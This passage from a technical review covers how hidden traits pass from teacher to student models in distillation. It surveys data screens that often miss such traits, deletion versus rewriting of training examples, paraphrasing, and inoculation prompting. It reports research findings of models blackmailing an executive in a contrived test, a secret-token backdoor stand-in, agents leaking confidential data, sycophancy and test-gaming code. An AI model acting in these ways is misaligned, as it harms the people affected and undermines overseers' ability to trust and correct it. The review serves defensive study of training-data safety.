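The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on four datasets from which people and language models had removed any visible link to the preference. A keyword filter and a GPT-4o judge detected nothing in any of them.

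| Preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are good. For Reagan, a developer would have expected a mild preference but got an overwhelming one, and for New York the prediction was in the wrong direction. The method raised no false alarms on ordinary data, but only after the team set thresholds that differed between models and tasks. The team also reports the best prediction from a range of strengths, and a developer with new data wouldn't know which strength to choose. At a strength of about 3, the model began to produce nonsense.

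Wang and colleagues also tried to predict unsafe answers, which are harder to predict than preferences. Training on harmless instruction data with no safety topics raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%; the method had predicted 52.1%. For secure and insecure computer code, it predicted about 45% each, and the actual rates were 47.85% for the secure code and 45.4% for the insecure code. The method predicted the right direction each time, but the changes were small. It scores only whole datasets, and the team did not test it on a mixture of biased and ordinary examples.

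Hadley and Gultepe compared average activations on the teacher's number sequences with those on ordinary sequences and found no trace of the teacher's favourite animal. Gradients, which show how training would change the model, did point towards the animal in Gemma when a steering vector had given the teacher its preference. The signal was weaker in Llama and absent in both models when the preference came from a prompt. Even where the signal existed, the researchers doubt they could have recognised it without knowing the right direction in advance. Comparing average activations may work on some kinds of text even if it fails on bare numbers, but nobody has established which kinds.

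### Checking for a suspected bias

If a developer suspects a particular bias, there is a more direct check. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, put the bias into a sentence $b$ and measure how much that sentence raises the probability of each answer $r$ to its prompt $q$:

$$w=\log p(r\mid q,b)-\log p(r\mid q).$$

Answers written by a biased teacher should become more likely when the model first reads a sentence stating the bias. Almost any added sentence shifts the probabilities, so the researchers also try 20 neutral sentences of the same form. For a stereotype about Muslims, one neutral sentence is "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". They flag the dataset if the average shift for the biased sentence is more than three standard deviations above the average for the neutral ones.

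The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. By the same arithmetic used above for testing a teacher, zero false alarms in 12 datasets is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 22%. The screen caught the religious bias in all six datasets but the bias about men and leadership in only one of six. Cho and colleagues say that detection tracks how strongly a bias passes to students. But in their results, the leadership bias passed more strongly on average than the racial bias, which the screen caught in five of six datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that the biases the screen misses are the ones that pass weakly.

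The scoring model also has to match the model that wrote the data. When the researchers used a scoring model from another family, the screen flagged even neutral data.

### Recovering a trait nobody has named

A developer with no suspect can try to work out what instruction would have produced the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from a simple fact about teachers whose trait comes from a system prompt. Of all possible prompts $s$, the teacher's own gives the lowest expected value of

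$$-\log p(y\mid x,s),$$

where $y$ is the teacher's answer to request $x$. No other prompt can fit the answers better than the one that generated them. This assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but it suggests looking for a prompt that fits well.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the SALVE method first trains a "soft prompt", a string of 128 adjustable vectors in place of words, to make the data as likely as possible while the model's weights stay fixed. It then asks the same model to state its system prompt in plain language. The replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the four versions that best fit a sample of 256 training examples at each step.

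On number sequences from teachers that loved a particular animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. SALVE also recovered the animal from data that barely changed Llama students under the usual training. Those students did pick up the preference when the researchers added 16 arbitrary tokens to the system prompt. A positive result therefore means that the data could pass on the trait, though it may not do so to a particular student.

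SALVE has also worked on traits that matter for safety. Hu and colleagues selected two sets of 25,000 comparisons from a real preference dataset. Training on one set made students more sycophantic, and training on the other made them misaligned. For almost every student model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which a separate auditor could identify the trait. Randomly chosen comparisons almost always gave generic prompts. But the recovered prompts can include invented details. One sycophantic prompt combined a promise to give only compliments with the phrase "very judgmental about carbs". A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effect in a large dataset. The researchers tested only data that they had built to carry a trait, mostly by using a prompt, whereas OpenAI's goblins came from a reward.

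*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline for screening preference data. It uses a model's internal features to suggest which concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so that a person can decide which of those concepts the model should learn.

### Tracing a behaviour to examples

Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods that look for text the model has memorised from methods that use gradients to estimate an example's influence. Only the gradient methods can find examples that influence a behaviour without resembling it. The survey treats attribution as a step after training, but a developer could train a small student first, apply attribution to it, and use the scores to screen the data for the real one.

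Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried this on emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Filtering by influence scores could substantially weaken or strengthen the misalignment. Filtering by a harmfulness score could do the same without access to the model's weights, so this simpler method may be enough for openly bad advice. Influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them and less well on other model families, which limits how much a developer can save by using a different model for the trial.

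### Where a hidden trait is carried

According to Madl, a screen can work well in one experiment and fail in another because its success depends on the trait's carrier. The carrier is the part of the network whose removal stops the transfer without harming ordinary behaviour.

Its pre-training screen follows from the theorem about shared starting weights. Let $d$ be the change in the teacher's weights as it learned the trait, and $\Delta$ the first step the data would make the student take. Madl calls the cosine between them coverage:

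$$\text{coverage}=\frac{d\cdot\Delta}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

Calculating it takes a single gradient, but the developer needs the teacher's weights from before and after it acquired the trait.

In the small digit-recognising network, coverage predicted transfer very well. Its AUROC over 54 kinds of random noise was 0.997. AUROC is the chance that a case with transfer scores higher than a case without, and guessing gives 0.5. Madl expected one kind of fine-grained noise to teach the student little, but the screen predicted 81.5% accuracy on the digits and the student reached 82.5%.

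A language model can learn its teacher's preference for a word even when that word is left out of training. Madl trained a teacher to favour one word, such as "seven", then trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every other word. The students' probability of writing "seven" still rose from under 0.01% to about 50%. The model's last layer links number words, as it links "owl" to "087", so training the students to write "six", "eight" and "nine" more often also made them write "seven" more often.

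The trait passed just as well to a student with a different base model, because models trained separately on similar text develop similar associations between words. Coverage still fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which would have falsely reassured a developer. On a small Qwen model, coverage predicted which words would transfer no better than chance. At a setting with 20% false alarms, it missed 70% of the words that transferred.

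These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for all the related words, which carry much more information than sampled text. When Madl used number sequences instead, the same route produced only a small effect. This fits the earlier evidence that linked tokens don't explain most of the owl result.

Madl's more successful detector works on a trained student, so to use it before the main run, a developer would have to train a trial student first. The detector compares the student's word probabilities with those of control students whose teacher had no trait, and flags the word whose probability has risen most. Its AUROC was 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen. With 30 control students, it raised false alarms for 6.7% of clean students.

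Flagging a word also makes a repair possible. Madl edited the flagged word's weights in the last layer to remove what they shared with the weights of the most closely related words. The probability of "seven" dropped from about 50% to below 0.1%, with no change in the quality of ordinary text, while a random edit of the same size did nothing. Excluding words from training works less well. When Madl excluded a public blocklist of offensive terms, all five of the listed words tested still became more likely.

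Both the detector and the repair depend on the trait being tied to a word. Madl also trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims, and excluded words of agreement and correction from the students' training. The students still acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency. The behaviour remained when Madl joined a student's inner layers to the original last layer, but disappeared when the original inner layers were joined to the student's last layer. The word scan flagged these students, but editing the flagged words left the sycophancy unchanged. Coverage was slightly above zero and too uniform to be useful.

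A trait that depends on an unknown trigger is harder to test for than sycophancy, which a developer can check by making false claims to the model. Madl used a harmless stand-in for a backdoor: a teacher that refused requests marked as restricted unless the prompt contained a secret token. Students learned this policy almost completely. On neutral prompts, the scan detected only a side effect, an increase in words that signal compliance. A search for other prompts that would unlock the behaviour also failed.

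### Choosing a screen

The screens differ in what a developer must have before using them:

| Screen | What it needs | Cost | Most complex trait tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations (Wang and colleagues) | A test for the trait; the student's weights | About 10–27% of training time | Unsafe answers |
| Probability shift (Cho and colleagues) | A sentence stating the bias; a model matching the teacher | 22 scoring passes over the data | Social stereotypes |
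| Prompt recovery (Hu and colleagues) | A model's weights | Training a soft prompt, then scoring several hundred candidate texts | Sycophancy, misalignment |
| Influence scores (Paulo and colleagues) | The behaviour; a trained trial student | A trial run, then gradients for the examples | Emergent misalignment |
| Coverage (Madl) | The teacher's weights before and after the trait | One gradient | Sycophancy, with little success |
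| Word scan (Madl) | A trial student and about 30 controls | Many small training runs | Sycophancy and a hidden trigger, with no usable repair |

If tests show that the teacher has a trait, the developer should filter out the examples that display it, then train a trial student and a control at the settings planned for the real run. The tests should also cover related traits, because Zhao and Zhong found that a student often picks up a trait related to its teacher's. Checking average activations takes less compute, but in the panda case it saved only about 35 minutes on one graphics processor, too little to justify risking an error like the one about Reagan. It makes more sense for ranking many datasets before a trial.

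The probability-shift screen is the best first step when the developer only suspects a trait and has a matching model. If the screen flags the data, the developer has good reason to rewrite it or leave it out. If it doesn't, the developer should still train a trial student on the data, because the screen missed nine of the 24 biased datasets.

When the developer doesn't suspect a particular trait, they can start with prompt recovery and then run the word scan and a broad set of behavioural tests on a trial student. If they train several trial students from the same teacher, each on a different task, they can use Egan and colleagues' method to look for a change the students all share. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, and the developer has to amplify that direction to see what it does. If none of these checks finds a problem, the developer has mostly ruled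 out simple traits that show all the time. They should still use a different teacher if they have other reasons to distrust this one and the student will do work where a hidden trigger could cause serious harm.

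## Deleting or rewriting examples in the training data

In several experiments, deleting the examples that seemed to carry a flaw and training the student on the rest made almost no difference. Having another model answer the same prompts removed most of the flaw in those experiments. Deletion does work on some datasets, apparently because of the examples that remain.

### Three traits in Gemini

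Because most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT, Google DeepMind saw the SFT data as a good place to remove unwanted traits, but filtering it often worked poorly. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published an investigation into the reasons, using three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The team asked it to summarise documents with 2026 dates, using 800 prompts, and counted how often it expressed doubt in its reasoning or its answer.
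- Blackmail: in a highly contrived test, the model handles a company's email, learns of an executive's affair and can use it as leverage.
- Negative emotion: a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.

### Exchanging answers between two pipelines

The team compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, an open model whose training data are public. After SFT, Gemini showed all three traits and Olmo did not. The two models differed in their base models, their SFT prompts and the answers to those prompts, so the team swapped these parts to see which one was the source of the traits.

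1. Train the Gemini base model on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. If a trait remains, either pretraining has fixed it in place or neither set of prompts teaches the model how to behave in the test.
2. Train the same base model on Olmo's prompts with answers from a finished Gemini model. If the trait appears here but not in the first run, the answers are responsible.
3. Mix the two sets of answers, and vary which prompts get which, to narrow down the answers that matter.

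The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's SFT data. The original answers to these prompts came from two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team then had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer the same prompts. It also had two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, answer them to check that the original answers weren't unusual.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3 Flash trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it trained on any of the other teachers' answers. All the prompts came from Olmo, so the student took on both traits from its teacher's answers. The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so a teacher's own score can understate the risk to its student.

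Negative emotion, by contrast, fell as soon as the prompts changed, and which model answered them made little difference. Something in Gemini's usual prompts, or in the answers to them, probably produces the negative emotion, but the team did not pursue this.

Olmo doesn't blackmail, probably because it is too weak to notice the opportunity, but this doesn't explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash. After training on Olmo's answers, Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

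### Same prompts, deleted or rewritten

The team first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers. These runs provided a baseline, because replacing a random twentieth of the answers should remove only about a twentieth of the date confusion.

A judge then picked out five groups of prompts based on the answers. For 734 prompts, one of the two answers mentioned a date; for 540, one involved roleplay; for 2,327, one mentioned that the model might be in a simulation; and for 210, one was a refusal. The fifth group was 89 refusals from WildGuardMix, one of the datasets in Olmo's SFT data. The team did four training runs for most groups. The table shows the results for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts.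 The pattern was the same for both.

| Prompts in the group | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |

In the last two runs, the student never saw Gemini's answers to these prompts. Deleting the prompts barely changed the trait, but rewriting them removed it, even though they made up only 5 to 7% of the data.

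The choice of which answers to rewrite matters, at least for date confusion. Replacing the answers in the other groups affected that trait no more than replacing the same number of answers at random. By contrast, almost every replacement affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate of a student otherwise trained on Olmo's answers.

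### Conmy's replication with open models

In July 2026, Conmy repeated parts of the study with models that anyone can download. One experiment cost about $3 for the teacher's answers and $30 for the training. Conmy used 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection. The teachers and students came from different model families, which makes subliminal learning unlikely.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time in the test. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a large Nvidia model that had already been trained for chat and rarely blackmails. A judge found that 844 prompts, or 4.2% of the data, involved roleplay. Another open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the replacement answers.

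| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all the prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with roleplay prompts rewritten by Qwen | 8.7% |

The rate after ordinary distillation varied between 21% and 31% across three training runs, so the tiny difference that deletion made is not meaningful. Rewriting removed about four fifths of the increase in the student's blackmail rate. Qwen itself blackmailed only 2% of the time. The trait didn't pass to every student. When Conmy used a small Qwen base model in place of Nemotron, it blackmailed in at most 1% of trials.

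Conmy tested stricter deletion of examples showing negative emotion, with Gemma 3 as the teacher and the small Qwen base model as the student. A judge removed the 1,011 of 20,000 examples that had any trace of negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale, above a student whose teacher was a Llama model. Conmy then removed every example flagged in at least one of three passes by the judge. This nearly doubled the deletions, to 1,988, but the average fell only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Of the newly deleted examples, 93% had never scored above 2, so most were borderline cases.

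These scores are low, and most of the distressed replies were mild. The results are also hard to reconcile with the Gemini study, in which changing the teacher made little difference to negative emotion. The studies used different models and teachers, and nobody has yet worked out which of those differences matters.

The last experiment dealt with political censorship. Conmy's teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The student, a small Llama base model, denied about 1% before training and over 30% afterwards. Deleting examples could hardly help, because a classifier found that only four of the 20,000 touched on sensitive Chinese topics.

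There was almost nothing to rewrite either, so Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. The student's false denials fell to about 5% when Gemma 3 answered these prompts honestly, but rose to 48% when Qwen answered them. The test questions were different but covered the same subjects as the added prompts, so it is not very surprising that the answers carried over. The experiment does show how few relevant answers were needed, since 660 outweighed 20,000 others.

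### Rival explanations

Google's researchers started with seven possible reasons why deletion fails. Their experiments ruled out some for particular traits and left others open.

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining has fixed the trait, whatever the SFT data | Against it for date confusion and blackmail, which went away with other models' answers |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Against it for the same two traits, because the prompts stayed the same; possible for negative emotion |
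| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the student falls back on habits from pretraining | Against it as the main cause of the same two traits; possible for negative emotion |
| Subliminal learning | Weak evidence against it, because teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as it has read that Gemini acts | Against a simple version, because the three traits did not change together |
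| The student infers a whole character from the answers, and the flaw is part of that character | Consistent with the results |
| Mild traces of the flaw escape the filter, and the student generalises from them | Consistent with the results |

Conmy tested the idea that the student takes on its teacher's identity. After retraining without any answers that mentioned Google, Gemma, DeepMind or related names, the student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as negative as before. Gaps in the training prompts could still explain flaws in other models. Anthropic, for example, considered gaps in safety training as a possible reason Claude 4 chose to blackmail in the same kind of test.

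The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are that the model infers a character from the training data and that it learns from mild traces of the flaw. Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* provides some evidence for the first. They trained an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven habits, including using bold type, leaning liberal, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They used a judge, activations and gradients to score every example for its likely contribution to each habit, then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this generally reduced the habit no more than deleting examples at random.

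Rosser and Lee also trained a student only on coding problems. It still leaned liberal and presented both sides of arguments, although coding answers can contain few traces of either habit. It used bold type and validated feelings less than a student trained on all the data, and it refused no more than it had before training. Their best guess is that the model had already learned an assistant's character, including most of these habits, in the stage of training before SFT. Almost any examples of an assistant at work would then bring out that character, even if the developer had deleted the examples that show the habits.

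### What fills the gap

A simple model of generalisation shows why deletion can fail. Suppose that $t_i$ is 1 if the flawed teacher wrote answer $i$ and 0 if a clean model did, and that $w_i$ measures how closely the prompt resembles the test. If the student's tendency $T$ to show the flaw is a weighted average of what it trained on, then

$$T=\frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

As a made-up example, give each of 540 roleplay prompts a weight of 20 and each of the other 9,460 prompts a weight of 1. If the flawed teacher answered them all, $T=1$. Deleting the roleplay prompts removes the same amount from the top and bottom of the fraction, so $T$ is still 1. Rewriting them removes their weight only from the top:

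$$T=\frac{9{,}460}{9{,}460+10{,}800}\approx 0.47.$$

Rewriting 540 prompts at random would leave $T$ at about 0.95. When the student has no examples of roleplay, it behaves in roleplay the way its teacher behaves in other contexts. Google's researchers describe neighbouring behaviour that "leaks in" after examples are deleted. Rewritten prompts give the student other examples to learn from.

The formula assumes that each of the teacher's answers pushes the student slightly towards the flaw, an assumption that needs explaining. The formula fits date confusion better than blackmail, which didn't rise in proportion to Gemini's share of the data.

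Neighbouring text can have the same effect within a single example. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an AI agent using software tools. In some of them, the agent did harmful things such as shutting down another agent's process. A Llama model trained on these records leaked confidential information in 24.9% of trials of a separate test, up from 4.6% before training. The rate was still 24.6% when the model was trained on the records with every harmful step deleted, but it was 15.5% when Gemini wrote new training records that were harmless from the start.

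So starting afresh worked better than cutting out the harmful steps, although the model's rate was still well above its original level. The harmless parts of the first set came from a model that had been writing about a misbehaving agent, and the order of the steps or the choice of tools may have reflected that, though Dixit doesn't establish which. Each rate comes from a single test prompt, so the figures could change with different wording.

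Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that banning one expression of a trait from a teacher model's output can make another appear. They told a model to love snails, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and banned one set of tokens after another. When they banned digits, it wrote "Snail" over and over. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned those first letters too, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". They also tried milder bans that kept the lists intact, such as forbidding an 8 as the second digit when the teacher overused it. In 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, the teacher then overused another character.

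The bans are only an analogy for deletion, because they changed what the teacher wrote, while a developer deletes from text that already exists. A visible trace also doesn't always pass to a student. In one of Kim and Choi's comparisons, between a teacher that loved ravens and one that loved snails, the widest ban left the difference between the teachers' outputs at 81% of its earlier size but cut the transfer to students to a quarter of its earlier level.

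### Where deletion works

Deletion has worked better when the flawed examples were explicit and the rest of the data taught the opposite. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied a flaw that arose in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to write the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

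To find the pairs responsible, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which DPO had turned a refusal into compliance. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and averaged the differences into a single vector $v$. They then scored every training pair by

$$s=\cos\bigl(v,\;h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})\bigr),$$

where $h(y^{+})$ and $h(y^{-})$ are the average activations for the accepted and rejected answers. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction of the flaw. In the top-scoring pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused it.

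Deleting the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Switching the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Twenty models had written the answers in the pairs, and deleting every pair with an answer from any of the four most suspect models cut harmful answers by 84%. The ranking methods disagreed about which four were most suspect, so this result is better evidence that checking sources is useful than that any particular model was at fault.

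Deletion probably worked here because the data also contained pairs in which the refusal was preferred, and the model could learn from those once the pairs with the opposite preference were gone. Switching the labels goes further, because the model then learns to refuse the same prompts that deletion would remove. Rewriting can do this too, but it adds new text to the data.

Rosser and Lee's methods also worked when they knew the flaw's source. They trained a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples that a judge rated worst reduced this to zero, while deleting 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%. In *Concept Influence*, a model trained on only the "safest" 5% of a dataset kept its ability to follow instructions and showed substantially less harmful behaviour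 than one trained on all the data.

The OLMo 2 figures don't apply to a flaw that is spread thinly across the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Only 11 training examples showed a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give in wrongly in any of them. Deleting up to 60,000 examples chosen by the same scoring method had little effect.

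The cause seems to have been the choice of teachers. In about half the data, a large Qwen model had written every accepted answer and a very small one every rejected answer, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A student trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when all the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels isn't a usable fix, because it trains the student to prefer a much weaker model's answers. A developer could instead choose two teachers that are about equally sycophantic. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

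### Limits of rewriting

A developer who wants to rewrite a small part of the data has to find the right part. It isn't obvious that a model's answers to roleplay prompts would determine whether it blackmails an executive. Google's researchers chose most of their groups by guessing, and each group took up to four training runs to test. It would probably take fewer runs to start by swapping whole categories of answers, such as all the coding or all the creative writing, and then subdivide only the categories that make a difference. Software may replace some of the guessing. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes a method that predicts, before any training, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen, and traces each one to the data responsible. Its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

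The replacement teacher also passes on its own traits. In Conmy's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B supplied the clean roleplay answers that reduced blackmail, but it was also the source of the political falsehoods. Gemma 3 gave the honest answers about China, but it also passed on negative emotion. A developer should therefore screen the replacement for other flaws on the prompts it will answer. Dixit found that even harmless records had different effects depending on which model produced them. The Llama model leaked information in 15.5% of trials after training on Gemini's records and in 11.0% after training on Claude's, although Gemini and Claude had worked from the same tasks and instructions.

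The replacement needs to answer the prompt from scratch. If it only rewords the flawed teacher's answer, much of the trait can survive, as it did in *Imprinting*. Removing the visible sign of a habit may not be enough either. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from all their training answers, but the student still used bold just as often.

Even a successful rewrite may not fix the underlying cause. Google's researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play whatever role a scenario seems to offer. Rewriting its roleplay answers weakens that tendency but doesn't teach the student that blackmail is wrong. The student might still misbehave in a scenario that doesn't read like a story, and might become worse at the roleplay that users legitimately want. Conmy calls such fixes "whack-a-mole". Neither study reports how the rewritten answers affected the students' ordinary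 abilities, so a developer would have to measure those as well as a wider range of harmful behaviour.

### Good examples in families and in data

The family trials suggested that supplying a good example works better than removing bad ones, and the results of the roleplay and date experiments fit that idea. The parallel is limited, because a mother in treatment had to practise responding differently despite her own upbringing, while a student trained on rewritten data never sees the flawed answers to those prompts and so has much less to overcome. Training a student on the flawed answers first and the clean ones afterwards would be a closer parallel.

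A supportive adult may also help a child in many parts of life, whereas clean answers reduced date confusion only to the extent that they dealt with dates. Nothing in the method checks whether an example is good. The 660 prompts about China moved the student towards whichever teacher had answered them, so the benefit depends entirely on the developer's judgement of that teacher.

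## Training on a flawed teacher's outputs without absorbing the trait

Rewriting a flawed teacher's answers also removes whatever skill those answers contained. If no clean model can solve the same problems, a developer may prefer to keep the answers and change how the student trains on them. In experiments, some of these changes blocked nearly all of the transfer of a simple preference while the student still learned mathematics. There is less evidence on more dangerous traits, and some methods only hide the trait until a particular prompt brings it back.

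### One test of skill and trait

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, compared four kinds of change on the same task. They considered a developer who wants to give a weaker, trusted model the ability of a stronger, untrusted one without its possible misalignment. They also tested whether students confess to behaviour their teachers hide.

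The teacher was Qwen3-30B, with a system prompt that made it love owls, wolves or elephants. It answered a mixture of everyday requests (60%) and olympiad mathematics problems (40%). The researchers threw out any answer that contained the animal's name or one of 20 related words, and any that a judge flagged. They included the everyday requests because answers to mathematics problems alone passed on too little of the preference to study. The student was Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model that is worse at mathematics. The researchers trained it on 16,000 answers, then asked it to name its favourite animal and tested it on new olympiad problems that the teacher could solve.

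| Training | Names the teacher's animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40% |
| Ordinary distillation: 16,000 answers, seen once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 answers, seen 16 times | 2% | About the same as ordinary distillation |
| Prompts paraphrased | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Whole answers paraphrased | 5% | 53% |

The figures are averages over the three animals. About 15% of the student's gain in mathematics came from learning the required answer format, and the rest was real improvement.

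Repeating answers gave the best result in the table. The researchers kept the amount of training constant, so a student with fewer answers saw each one more often. With eight or sixteen passes, the preference rose at first and then declined. Accuracy at mathematics did not fall steadily as the number of different answers shrank, and it was highest for the student that saw 4,000 answers four times. The researchers suspect that a student that sees the same answers repeatedly memorises their wording instead of picking up the faint pattern they share. Feng and colleagues gave a similar reason for the weak transfer they saw when students made many passes over a small set of number sequences. Neither group has tested this explanation directly.

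Repetition may not work equally well for every skill. At the 60/40 mix, a set of 1,000 answers contains only about 400 mathematics problems, too few to teach much new mathematics. The student visibly picked up the teacher's long, self-correcting way of working, which a few hundred examples may be enough to teach. A student that has to learn facts about medicine or law would probably lose more from seeing fewer examples.

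### Paraphrasing and mixing

The student model wrote the paraphrases, so no second flawed model was involved. Its paraphrases of whole answers were often much shorter than the originals and left out some of the working, which helps explain the drop to 53%. When it paraphrased a few paragraphs at a time, it kept about 90% of the gain in mathematics and about 30% of the rise in the preference. Paraphrasing only the prompts left the teacher's reasoning unchanged and did not reduce accuracy, but about two thirds of the rise in the preference remained.

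Paraphrasing was less effective in other studies. Much of the trait in *Imprinting* survived it, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a trait passed between copies of the same model even through faithful paraphrases. The teacher and student in the mathematics experiment came from different model families, which may have made the trait easier to block by paraphrasing.

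Prasanna and colleagues also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own. The student picked up less of the preference, but it also improved less in mathematics, and the tradeoff was no better than in ordinary distillation.

Mixing in clean data can also make a flaw harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. Another experiment mixed insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. A developer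 who dilutes flawed data should therefore test the student on prompts that resemble the flawed part.

### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompts. The developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, trains the student on the flawed answers as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups came up with the idea independently and published papers with the same main title in October 2025.

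In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics problems, written in capital letters. A model trained in the ordinary way learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, even though that training included no English answers. It often still used capitals.

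The proposed explanation is that the instruction leaves the student less to learn. At each token, training raises the score of the target token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the student already gives it. Suppose a student gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.80 with it. The push towards the Spanish word is then 0.95 without the instruction and 0.20 with it. Telling the student to speak Spanish doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the push towards capitals stays about as strong.

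If this is right, an instruction should work only when the student already connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by first training a small Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers. When those examples came with the usual "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German as Bob too. It kept answering in Spanish as Bob when the examples came with "You are Alice" instead. If they skipped the first stage, so that the model had not learned to connect Alice with German, "You are Alice" no longer prevented the German from spreading.

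Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, measured whether the student still gained the skill. In each of their four settings, the training data taught a useful task along with a bad habit:

| Useful task | Bad habit in the data | What the added instruction asked for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Code that passes only the visible test | Code that works only on that test | 0.57 |
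| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | Higher ratings for those reviews | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with the user's answer | Treating the user's answer as correct | 0.57 |
| Replying persuasively to online posts | Insults | A mean reply | 0.69 |

With well-chosen instructions, the habit weakened in every setting and the student kept most of the skill. In the coding task, every training example was a cheating solution, yet with two of the four instructions the student wrote more correct programs after training than before. It could still use those solutions to learn Python syntax and how to follow a request.

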